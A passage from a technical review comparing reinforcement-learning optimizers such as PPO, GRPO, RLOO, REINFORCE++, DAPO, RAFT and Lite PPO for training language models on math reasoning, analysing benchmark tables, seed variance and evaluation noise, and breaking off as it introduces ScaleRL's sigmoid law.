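Zhou's self-published report, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Math Reasoning*, covers more methods on a smaller model. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each run lasted 675 steps at the same learning rate, with 128 prompts per batch, eight rollouts per prompt and a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. Zhou doesn't name the training problems.

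Several methods on the list change how an update treats tokens whose importance ratio has moved away from 1, including GSPO and CISPO, described earlier. SAPO replaces the hard clip with a smooth curve that gradually reduces a token's gradient. GMPO combines the ratios of a response's tokens with a geometric mean, so a single extreme ratio has less influence. TIS and IcePop correct for small mismatches between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them.

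Zhou tested every model on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 32 answers per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, and over four on the rest. The table shows the percentage scores on two of the benchmarks and the average of all six.

| Configuration | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPO | 30.83 | 85.15 | 48.91 |
| Dr. GRPO | 29.90 | 84.30 | 48.59 |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | 29.90 | 85.05 | 48.59 |
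| GMPO | 30.42 | 83.95 | 48.54 |
| RLOO | 27.60 | 84.30 | 48.23 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 29.38 | 84.10 | 48.22 |
| PPO | 30.42 | 83.10 | 47.91 |
| GRPO | 29.27 | 84.10 | 47.83 |
| GSPO | 28.85 | 83.50 | 47.50 |
| GRPO with TIS | 28.02 | 83.80 | 47.38 |
| GRPO with IcePop | 28.44 | 83.65 | 47.25 |
| REINFORCE++ | 27.40 | 83.65 | 47.17 |
| CISPO | 28.65 | 81.75 | 46.40 |
| DAPO | 24.69 | 81.70 | 45.68 |
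| Before training | 19.58 | 74.95 | 38.00 |

All 14 configurations improved the model. Zhou puts the smallest gain at 7.34 points, but the table gives 45.68 − 38.00 = 7.68. The largest gain, SAPO's 10.91 points, matches the table.

PPO and GRPO are practically tied, 0.08 points apart. Zhou found that GRPO cut training time by nearly 30%, so in this setting the critic adds considerable training time with no visible benefit. PPO's lead over GRPO was larger in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, at 1.7 points on held-out Omni-MATH and 0.8 on MATH500. Both differences are much smaller than those that a broken or repaired critic produced on long answers.

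Zhou explains the order of the other methods by their design, but the results don't support several of these explanations. Zhou attributes Dr. GRPO's 0.76-point lead over GRPO to removing the division by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by length and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Removing the penalty alone raised GRPO's score by 0.39 points, about half of that lead. SAPO and GMPO also run without the penalty, so GRPO without it is the proper baseline for all three methods. Against that baseline, SAPO's lead falls from 1.08 to 0.69 points and GMPO's from 0.71 to 0.32.

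Zhou attributes RLOO's lead over GRPO to the leave-one-out baseline. That baseline only rescales the mean-centered advantages, by 8/7 for groups of eight, so the lead must come from another difference between the methods, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation, or from chance. Against GRPO without the penalty, RLOO leads by only 0.01 points.

For SAPO, the formula itself limits how much could have changed. For a token with importance ratio $\rho$, SAPO replaces the ratio in the objective with

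$$f(\rho)=\frac{4}{\tau}\,s\big(\tau(\rho-1)\big),\qquad f'(\rho)=4\,s\,(1-s),$$

where $s$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ controls how sharply the curve bends. At $\rho=1$, $s$ is one half and the slope $f'$ is exactly 1, the same as for GRPO. Zhou split each batch of rollouts into two updates. In the first one, every ratio is 1, so SAPO and GRPO without the penalty compute the same update from the same rollouts. They can differ only in the second, after a single small step.

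The same reasoning applies to every method that changes only clipping or the importance ratio. DAPO used 16 updates per round of sampling, so the ratios can drift further. With two updates, we would expect GRPO, GSPO, GMPO and SAPO to score similarly, so their close scores are little evidence of how they compare when rollouts are reused more heavily.

DAPO and CISPO are the only configurations well below the rest. They are also the only two that, in Zhou's formulas, average the loss over all tokens of a group together, but this may not explain their poor results, because Dr. GRPO also gives all tokens within a group equal weight and is near the top. Another possible cause is DAPO's length penalty, which was designed for answers of up to 20,480 tokens. If the penalty zone kept its original width of 4,096 tokens under Zhou's shorter limit, it would cover about half of the allowed length, and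 this model writes long answers. Zhou doesn't give the setting, so this is a guess.

### Spread as a share of the gain

A three-point difference between optimizers means little without knowing how much training improved the model at all. One way to relate the two is to divide the distance between the best and worst optimizer by the average gain over the untrained model:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{best score}-\text{worst score}}{\text{mean score after training}-\text{score before training}}.$$

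A third study, *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026), allows the same calculation. It compares GRPO with six modifications meant to make the policy explore more. Three are established techniques, such as an entropy bonus or a higher sampling temperature. The other three, B3PO, M3PO and C3PO, are introduced in the paper and add random noise to the policy's weights while it generates rollouts. The methods are more alike than PPO and RLOO are, but the study has the advantage of testing all seven on two models, OLMo-3 7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both first fine-tuned on written solutions.

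| Comparison | Methods | Mean gain | Best minus worst | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, held-out Omni-MATH | 6 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Yue and colleagues, MATH500 | 6 | 40.4 | 2.1 | 5% |
| Zhou, average of six benchmarks | 14 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 33% |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, OLMo-3 | 7 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 33% |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math | 7 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 30% |

Four of the five shares lie between 27% and 33%. On average, the gap between the best and worst listed methods in these experiments was about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the share was much smaller on MATH500.

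These shares depend heavily on the weakest entries. Without ReMax, the share on held-out Omni-MATH falls to 18%. Without DAPO and CISPO, Zhou's share falls to 17%. The choice among methods that worked reasonably well therefore matters less than the table implies. Comparing more methods also tends to widen the spread, because each added run is another chance of an unusually high or low score.

Some of the 40-point gain on MATH500 probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form, which any of the six optimizers can teach. Yue and colleagues tested the base model without worked examples in the prompt, and they note that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical answers under those conditions. Including this easy, shared gain in the total makes the differences between optimizers look smaller by comparison. The held-out Omni-MATH figure has the same weakness, though the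 problems are harder and formatting probably accounts for fewer points.

### Rankings that don't carry over

Five methods appear in both of the larger comparisons, counting Zhou's plain version of REINFORCE++. Their order is almost reversed between the two on MATH500, the only benchmark the comparisons share. An optimizer that was better in general should rank high in both.

| Rank on MATH500 | Yue and colleagues | Zhou |
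|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAPO (75.6) | RLOO (84.3) |
| 2 | REINFORCE++ (75.4) | GRPO (84.1) |
| 3 | PPO (75.2) | REINFORCE++ (83.65) |
| 4 | RLOO (75.0) | PPO (83.1) |
| 5 | GRPO (74.4) | DAPO (81.7) |

The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.8, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Neither list reliably predicts the other, but with five methods and such small gaps, this is not evidence that the true order reverses. The correlation rises to 0.5, and RLOO comes first in both lists, if the comparison uses each study's broader measure: held-out Omni-MATH for Yue and colleagues, and the average of six benchmarks for Zhou.

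The studies started from different models, one a base model and the other already trained on long reasoning, so the ranking may really differ between them. Venkatkrishna and colleagues isolated this factor better by changing the model while keeping the code and problems the same. Raising the sampling temperature when entropy fell, a technique from a recipe called Polaris, was the worst of the seven methods on OLMo-3, 1.5 points below GRPO, but was 0.4 points above GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math. C3PO and M3PO, two of the new methods, were first and second on both models.

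Versions of one method can also differ more than methods with different names. Zhou's two versions of REINFORCE++ are 1.4 points apart, and the better one subtracts each group's mean before normalizing over the batch. Only DAPO and CISPO differ from plain GRPO by as much.

RLOO's lead over GRPO is the most consistent result. RLOO scored higher on both of Yue and colleagues' tests and on Zhou's average. Dr. GRPO also outscored GRPO in Zhou's runs and in Hou's. Neither RLOO nor Dr. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so these results give some support for leaving that division out. In Zhou's data, though, most of the difference disappears once GRPO also drops the penalty.

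### Noise from the evaluation

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few lucky answers can move a score noticeably, and averaging over several answers per problem reduces this noise only slowly. With eight answers per problem, Venkatkrishna and colleagues report standard errors of 2.1 to 3.7 points for individual years of AIME. Their largest improvement over GRPO on any year, 5.8 points, is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference.

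Averaging over six benchmarks reduces the noise much further, to standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points. C3PO's average lead over GRPO is 1.1 points on OLMo-3 (about 1.5 standard errors) and 1.5 points on Qwen2.5-Math (about 2.9 standard errors), so the averages are stronger evidence than the more striking gains on AIME.

The same calculation applies to Zhou's averages. Given the sizes of the six test sets and the number of answers per problem, random sampling of answers contributes a standard error of at most about 0.5 points to each average. If 12 equally good models had errors of this size, the best would beat the worst by about 1.6 points on average. Without DAPO and CISPO, the remaining 12 configurations span 1.74 points. Sampling error alone could therefore explain nearly all of their spread, so their ranking is almost uninformative. DAPO scores 2.15 points below GRPO, a gap of about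 three standard errors of the difference, which is too large to attribute to sampling error.

Yue and colleagues' scores have much less sampling error. They sampled 256 answers to each of the 821 held-out problems, more than 200,000 per model, so the standard error from sampling is about 0.1 points. A different set of problems might favor a different optimizer, but all six models were tested on the same problems, which removes much of that variation from the comparison. The 4.3-point spread is therefore a real difference between the six trained models, but attributing it to the optimizers requires knowing how much two runs of the same optimizer would differ.

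### Noise from the training run

The random seed affects the order of the prompts and the rollouts the policy samples, and those rollouts determine the next update. If the policy finds a correct answer to a hard problem early on, it will sample different answers from then on than it otherwise would have. Only retraining can reveal this variation between runs, however thoroughly a finished model is tested.

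*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under three seeds and tested it on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Pass@1 rose from 6.3% before training to 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7%. The 1.1-point range is more than half the average gain of 1.9 points. With 256 answers per problem, the standard error from sampling is below 0.2 points, so most of the range comes from differences between the training runs.

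The paper's own method, Cue-GRPO, gives extra credit to correct solutions that use uncommon approaches. With the same three seeds, it scored 8.3%, 8.6% and 8.2%.

| Seed | GRPO | Cue-GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 |

With seed 42, which the main experiment used, the method improved pass@1 by 1.0 point, but the average improvement over three seeds was 0.1. Cao and colleagues designed the method to improve results over many attempts, and it led on that measure with every seed.

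These small runs updated only a set of added weights, using 1,000 training problems and answers of at most 1,024 tokens, so the gain was also small. The repeated runs described earlier differed by similar amounts, 1.5 points for Hou's Dr. GRPO and at most 1 point for VAPO.

Variation is far larger when training is unstable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming with REINFORCE and with GRPO, using five seeds for each. Each run had ten blocks of 20 steps, with each block continuing from the previous one. REINFORCE didn't normalize advantages, while GRPO centered rewards within each group and also changed a setting for how training alternates with sampling.

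At the end, REINFORCE averaged 11.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.2% to 18.3%, and GRPO averaged 20.7%, with an interval from 15.7% to 25.1%. The 8.9-point difference is larger than any gap between optimizers in the two main comparisons, but the intervals overlap. Three of the five GRPO runs ended at 11.3%, 19.1% and 25.4%, so with only one run per method, GRPO could have appeared no better than REINFORCE. On a 3B model the averages were much closer, at 6.8% for GRPO and 4.9% for REINFORCE.

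The untrained 7B model scored 25.0%, higher than either method's average. Accuracy typically rose within a block and then fell, and GRPO didn't prevent these falls. Lin's comparison therefore measures how well each optimizer limits the damage from a setup that tends to collapse. It is weak evidence about which one improves a model more when training goes well.

The same study shows that results from a few seeds can mislead. Lin tested CARE, a controller that decides after each block which version of the model to continue from and how to train it next. With three seeds on the 7B model, adding CARE to REINFORCE appeared to raise the score by 14.1 points. With two more seeds, the gain fell to about 2 points, because one exceptionally good run had produced most of the initial gain.

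### Do the differences exceed the noise?

Neither Yue and colleagues nor Zhou reports repeated training runs, so we can't answer this question from their data alone. We can, however, calculate how much run-to-run variation would produce their results by chance. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of six runs of the same algorithm differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of 14 runs differ by about 3.4.

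A standard deviation of 1.7 points would therefore produce Yue and colleagues' 4.3-point spread on held-out Omni-MATH even if all six optimizers were equally good. For Zhou's 3.2-point spread, a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, including evaluation noise, would be enough. The three GRPO runs by Cao and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and Hou's two Dr. GRPO runs imply one of about 1.1. These figures come from other models and tests, so they are only a rough guide. On this evidence, chance is enough to explain Zhou's results but is a less convincing explanation for Yue and colleagues'.

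Both rankings are most credible at their extremes. ReMax came last on all three of Yue and colleagues' problem sets, plausibly because its baseline is crude. DAPO scored too low in Zhou's runs for evaluation noise to explain, though a bad setting may be responsible. In the middle of either list, differences of a point or less are too small to justify a ranking.

Measuring such small differences reliably would take many runs. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1 point and the true difference between two optimizers is also 1 point. A researcher would need about 16 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, or about 224 runs for Zhou's 14 configurations. Detecting a true difference of 3 points would take only a few runs of each. The ScaleRL project used repeated runs to set a margin of error before comparing methods, which is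 more practical than testing every pair.

### What shared settings do to a comparison

Both main comparisons gave every optimizer the same learning rate, batch size and group size where these applied. No method could therefore have won because its inventors tuned it longer, but any of them may have run with settings that suit it badly.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues' results show how much a hyperparameter setting can matter. C3PO has a parameter $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in advantage estimation) that controls how much noise goes into the weights, with larger values giving less noise. On OLMo-3, C3PO's average score was 44.0% with $\lambda=10^9$, compared with 43.0% for GRPO. With $\lambda=10^{10}$ it was 41.4%, and with $10^8$ training collapsed and the score was zero. The best value differed between models, and they used $10^{10}$ for Qwen2.5-Math. If they had also used it for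 OLMo-3, C3PO would have ranked last on that model instead of first.

Shared settings can hurt PPO the most, because its critic adds several choices that the other methods don't have. The $\lambda$ used in advantage estimation was the main difference between the PPO runs that scored 5% and 48% on AIME 2024. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Zhou states which $\lambda$ they used. Their PPO scores are competitive, so they evidently avoided the worst choices, but a better-tuned critic might have raised the scores further.

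The same value of a setting can also have a different effect under each optimizer. GRPO divides advantages by a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its advantages are at least twice as large as those of a method that only subtracts the mean. Relative to the advantages, a fixed penalty for moving away from the reference model is then at least twice as large in the mean-only method.

Using the same settings for every optimizer can exaggerate the differences between them or hide them. A method that works poorly at the shared learning rate looks worse than it is. Two methods look equivalent if the shared setup barely uses the feature that distinguishes them, as with the clipping variants in Zhou's runs. A study could separate these effects by tuning each optimizer's settings individually with the same compute budget, then rerunning the best version of each with new seeds. Both main studies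 estimate only what happens when a developer swaps the optimizer and changes nothing else.

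## Simplified optimizers: REINFORCE++, rejection sampling and Lite PPO

In the shared-codebase comparisons, swapping the optimizer often changed scores by only a point or two, so some parts of these optimizers may be unnecessary. Several teams have tested this by removing the critic, the division by each group's standard deviation, training on wrong answers, or most of DAPO's additions.

### REINFORCE++: normalizing over the whole batch

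REINFORCE++ keeps PPO's clipped objective but has no critic. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, a different team from the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, define two versions. The basic version needs only one rollout per prompt. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(R)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(R)}.$$

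The version with a group baseline samples several rollouts per prompt. It first computes $A'_i=R_i-\text{mean}_{\text{group}}(R)$, as GRPO does, and then normalizes $A'$ over the batch. The table shows the advantages of right and wrong answers in a batch of three problems with eight rollouts each.

| Correct out of 8 | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++ with group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.92 / −1.09 | +2.53 / −0.36 |
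| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.92 / −1.09 | +1.44 / −1.44 |
| 8 | 0 | +0.92 | 0 |

Basic REINFORCE++ gives a correct answer the same credit however hard the problem is. It therefore raises the probability of all eight answers to the problem the policy has already mastered. These increases cancel out on average, but they add noise to each update.

With a group baseline, every advantage in the batch has the same divisor, so the three problems have the same relative weights as in Dr. GRPO. This fits Zhou's runs, where the two methods had identical average scores.

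### The case against normalizing within groups

Hu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is biased because each reward affects its own divisor. They model the rewards for one prompt as $R_i=\theta+\epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the true baseline and $\epsilon_i$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The true advantage is then $\epsilon_i$. For a group of $N$ rollouts with standard deviation $D$, they show that

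$$\mathbb{E}[D^2\mid\epsilon_i]=\frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\sigma^2+\frac{N-1}{N^2}\epsilon_i^2.$$

An unusually high or low reward increases the divisor $D$ and so shrinks its own advantage. In a group of eight, $D$ is about 1.5 times as large when one reward is three standard deviations from the baseline as when that reward equals the baseline. In a batch of 1,024, the same change in one reward increases $D$ by less than half a percent.

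The proof uses an odd standard for bias, under which an estimate is unbiased only if it equals $\epsilon_i$ on average. Dividing by any constant other than 1 fails this standard, and so does REINFORCE++, whose estimate approaches $\epsilon_i/\sigma$ in a large batch. The useful part of the argument is that GRPO's divisor varies between rollouts and prompts, while a divisor computed over the whole batch is nearly constant. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's varying divisor modestly shifts weight toward very easy and very hard problems, as described earlier.

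Their concern about stability is that when a group's rewards are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero and the advantages become very large. This can happen with graded rewards, as DAPO's length penalty example showed, but not with rewards of 0 and 1 at ordinary group sizes. With 0/1 rewards, batch normalization can produce larger advantages than group normalization. If 99% of the answers in a batch are correct, the standard deviation is 0.10 and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −9.9 under basic REINFORCE++, compared with −2.65 for a lone wrong answer under GRPO.

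Hu and colleagues also expect GRPO to overfit, since it rewards an answer for beating other answers to the same prompt rather than for being good overall. The same objection applies to RLOO and to their own version of REINFORCE++ with a group baseline.

### REINFORCE++ against GRPO

To test for overfitting, Hu and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested on AIME 2025. GRPO scored 95.0% on the training problems and 0.0% pass@1 on the new ones, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% and 2.5%. On the new problems, REINFORCE++ also had a pass@16 of 40.0%, against 0.4% for GRPO. Pass@16 can't exceed 16 times pass@1, so 40.0% is the highest value possible with a pass@1 of 2.5%. Reaching it requires that the model never solved the same problem twice, which is unlikely. REINFORCE++'s slower fit to the training problems is more believable, but few developers train on only 30 problems.

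With a normal training set, the differences were small. After training a Qwen2.5-Math base model on MATH problems, REINFORCE++ scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 (21.0% to 19.0%) and AMC 2023 (60.5% to 59.2%), but lower on MATH500 (72.0% to 73.0%). The gap was wider on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. GRPO did about as well as REINFORCE++ on puzzles with two or three characters, but worse on those with four or more.

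A further experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve contest problems using Python. REINFORCE++ with a group baseline averaged 24.1% over five contests, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. REINFORCE++ led GRPO by 5.3 points on AIME 2025 but by an average of only 0.6 points on the other four contests. The two methods also differ in how they estimate the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

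Hu and colleagues cite three later projects as independent support for batch normalization. One is ScaleRL, which tested it with much more compute. Another is the study that introduced Lite PPO, but that study isn't independent because Jian Hu, the lead author of REINFORCE++, coauthored it.

### Training only on correct answers

*Rejection sampling* discards all wrong answers, so no answer receives a negative update. In the version called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), the policy answers each prompt several times, a checker selects the correct answers, and training raises their log-probability. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems.

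They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's importance ratio and clipping because training updates the policy several times per batch. They tuned the batch size and learning rate separately for each method, which most comparisons don't do. The table gives average accuracy in percent over MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, with 16 answers per problem. They left out AIME because its 30 problems gave very noisy results.

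| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ comes within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, even though it doesn't learn from wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds, so gaps this small don't establish which method is better. PPO's low score on Qwen may reflect its critic, since they don't list $\lambda$ among the settings they tuned.

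Adding the importance ratio and clipping together improved RAFT by 3.8 points on Qwen. Both were necessary, because RAFT with the ratio but no clipping learned more slowly than plain RAFT. The gradient of the ratio $\rho$ is $\rho\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so a token whose probability has doubled since sampling gets twice the weight in the next update. When all updates are positive, each increase in a token's probability makes its next update larger, and only the clip stops this growth. Ahmadian and colleagues removed the clip without harm, but it had rarely been active in their runs.

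RAFT++, a rejection-sampling method, improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, so a short training run would have favored it. Its entropy then fell low and its progress slowed, while GRPO kept improving and overtook it. Clip-higher kept the entropy of RAFT++ more stable on Llama and improved its later results, which supports the view that the drop in entropy caused the slowdown.

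### Which prompts to discard

REINFORCE uses wrong answers too, yet it scored below RAFT++ on both models. To find out why GRPO did better, Xiong and colleagues tested several modified versions of REINFORCE on Llama. They used rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline, so when a prompt had four wrong answers, training made all four less likely.

Discarding prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong improved the training reward most. Discarding all-correct prompts did little by itself. Discarding both kinds, a version the researchers named Reinforce-Rej, gave slightly better rewards and a healthier entropy. Also dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that GRPO performs better mainly because it ignores all-wrong prompts, whose advantages are zero after it subtracts the group mean.

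The mechanism is plausible because when the policy has almost no chance of solving a problem, the expected gradient is close to zero, and lowering the probability of four wrong answers adds mostly noise. Reinforce-Rej is simpler than DAPO's dynamic sampling because it discards the same groups without sampling replacements.

One of their runs doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group mean from REINFORCE's rewards also sets the advantages of all-wrong and all-correct prompts to zero, but this version did not earn higher rewards than plain REINFORCE, and it moved further from the starting model. If ignoring those prompts were enough, it should have improved as Reinforce-Rej did. The only other step in GRPO's advantage is dividing by the standard deviation, which supposedly adds little. Reinforce-Rej can still match GRPO's final scores, but the reason is uncertain.

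### Only positive or only negative updates

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the role of wrong answers more directly by replacing GRPO's group-mean baseline with a constant. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 leaves only the positive updates from correct answers, and a baseline of 1 leaves only the negative updates from wrong ones. They trained on science problems, using either 8 or 1,024 examples.

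Both versions matched standard GRPO on pass@1 in both settings. Policy-gradient theory predicts this, because a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update as long as the rollouts are fresh. Rahman and colleagues kept them fresh by making exactly one update per batch. GRPO's division by response length would also have broken the equality, but they removed it. Under these conditions, updates that make correct answers more likely and updates that make wrong answers less likely are two noisy estimates of the same gradient.

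The negative-only run pushed down every answer to all-wrong prompts, which seems to conflict with the finding by Xiong and colleagues that such prompts do harm. The choice of problems probably explains the difference. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem before training and kept only problems with at least one correct and one wrong answer, spread evenly across difficulty levels. At the success rates they measured, only about 9% of groups of eight answers would be all wrong at the start of training. Xiong and colleagues describe no such filter and sampled groups of four, which are more often all wrong.

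Rahman and colleagues note a conflict with an earlier study. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that training on wrong answers alone often matched or beat GRPO, while training on correct answers alone had serious drawbacks. The table shows Zhu, Xia and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on 7,500 MATH problems.

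| Training | MATH pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 95.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 11.6 | 62.6 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 10.0 | 60.9 | 96.9 |

Training on correct answers alone gave this model its best pass@1 on two of the three tests, but at pass@256 on MATH, training on wrong answers led by 5.7 points. Zhu and colleagues explain this by how each kind of update moves probability between tokens. A positive update raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of every alternative, whereas a negative update lowers the sampled token and raises the others in proportion to their current probability, so plausible alternatives gain most.

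Their second model, Qwen3-4B, does show a conflict at pass@1. They trained it with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Training on correct answers alone did not improve it, whereas training on wrong answers alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH and GRPO brought it to 93.9%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the subject or the clipping may explain the disagreement. The number of updates also differed. Zhu and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 prompts into four updates, so after the first update the rollouts no longer came from the current policy and the theoretical equality no longer held exactly. Neither study tests these explanations.

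### Four techniques on Qwen3

The studies so far disagree partly because each used its own models and data. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) deliberately varied both. The team, mostly from Alibaba and unrelated to the Dr. GRPO team, tested individual techniques on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

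The three training sets had 5,000 problems each. The easy set came from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH, the medium set was the easiest part of the DeepMath-103k dataset, and the hard set was a sample from the same dataset weighted toward difficult problems. Runs lasted up to 500 steps and used PPO's clipped loss without a critic or a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The published configuration has a single seed, 42. Results appear as smoothed training curves, so the size of most effects is hard to estimate.

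The best way to normalize advantages depended on how hard the data were. On easy data, the policy soon got nearly everything right, so the standard deviation of the rewards shrank. Dividing by it inflated the advantages and destabilized training, so leaving out the division worked better. On hard data, the rewards stayed varied and the division made no difference. Liu and colleagues also compared two divisors after subtracting the group mean, though only on base models. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's.

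Liu and colleagues also report that batch normalization is more stable with rewards on a larger scale, and Hu and colleagues recommend rewards of −1 and +1 over 0 and 1 for basic REINFORCE++. The scale should make no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change in it. In REINFORCE++, a penalty inside the reward could matter more when the rewards are small. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero, so either their code treats rewards differently before normalizing them or the runs differed by chance.

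Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 (**clip-higher**) barely affected the entropy of the base models and sometimes lowered their accuracy, but it slowed the loss of entropy in the instruction-tuned models and improved their accuracy. At 1.2, clipping often affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can begin a new line of reasoning, while at 1.28 it mostly affected common words such as "is" and "the".

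The instruction-tuned 4B model did best with a limit of 1.32, the highest value tested, and the 8B model with 1.28. Liu and colleagues see signs of a "scaling law" for the small model, but a few settings and one seed are weak evidence for that.

The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO and VAPO reported gains from using clip-higher on a base model. Clipping was active on only about 0.3% of tokens in Liu and colleagues' base models, so changing the limit could affect few tokens. The limit matters more with DAPO's 16 updates per round of sampling.

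The better way to aggregate the loss depended on the model. On the 8B base model, averaging over all tokens led to faster learning and higher peak accuracy than averaging within each response, especially on harder data. On the instruction-tuned 8B model, averaging within each response was better on most datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model with stable reasoning doesn't need equal weight on every token. But the instruction-tuned models gained only about two percentage points in total from reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to tell the two loss rules apart.

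The benefit of overlong filtering, which removes cut-off answers from the loss, depended mainly on the limit on answer length, not the type of model. Filtering helped clearly with a limit of 8,000 tokens and very little with 20,000. Many of the answers cut off at the longer limit were repetitive text that never ended, so there was little useful reasoning to protect. At the shorter limit, more of them were sound but unfinished.

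The results partly support kalomaze's objection that filtering doesn't teach a model to finish on time. Models trained with filtering wrote longer answers than those trained without it under the 20,000-token limit, but shorter ones under the 8,000-token limit. On the instruction-tuned model, filtering also reduced the share of overlong answers that were endless repetition. In DAPO's ablation, filtering added 6 points at a limit of about 20,000 tokens, where Liu and colleagues would expect little benefit.

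### Lite PPO

Liu and colleagues combined the two techniques that had worked best on base models in these tests into *Lite PPO*. It subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and averages the loss over all tokens. It keeps PPO's standard clip and uses no critic, dynamic sampling or special treatment of long answers. Its advantage is nearly the same as that of REINFORCE++ with a group baseline, so Lite PPO mainly adds the token-level loss.

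Liu and colleagues report that Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO in average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. On the 4B base model, its accuracy kept rising on both easy and hard data, while the other two methods peaked and then collapsed. It also beat them on the 8B base model with hard data. The paper gives no table of final scores, so the exact margins are unknown. On the 4B model, the margins also depend on which checkpoints are compared, and the gap would be smaller between each method's best checkpoints than after the collapse.

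The comparison doesn't show which part of Lite PPO accounts for its lead over DAPO. Both methods average over all tokens, so the lead must come from the divisor or from leaving out DAPO's other features. One of those features, clip-higher, had already hurt base models in the team's own tests, which put DAPO at a disadvantage. A run with the group mean and token-level loss but no division would show whether dividing by the batch's standard deviation helps. There is reason to doubt that it does, because it made training unstable in the tests on easy data.

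The comparison also favored Lite PPO. The team chose Lite PPO's components using the same models, training sets and benchmarks it later used to compare the methods, whereas GRPO and DAPO were developed in other settings. A fairer test would use a new model and new problems, with several seeds per method.

The same dependence on setup prevents any general ranking of these optimizers. Four techniques with two options each give 16 recipes, and two model sizes, two model types and three difficulty levels give 12 settings, so testing every recipe in every setting would take 192 runs with one seed each. Liu and colleagues mostly changed one technique at a time, so the combination they chose may not be the best even for base models. For instruction-tuned models, their results favor averaging the loss within each response, which would replace one of Lite PPO's two techniques. They tested only Qwen3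 models and warn that other families may give different results.

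## ScaleRL: optimizer choices measured over 400,000 GPU-hours

Most of the comparisons so far stop after a few hundred training steps, when many of the models are still improving. The optimizer in the lead at that point may have a higher performance limit, or it may only improve the model faster. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to try to measure the two separately. They combined the options that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

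### The sigmoid law

The researchers plotted the pass rate on held-out problems against training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

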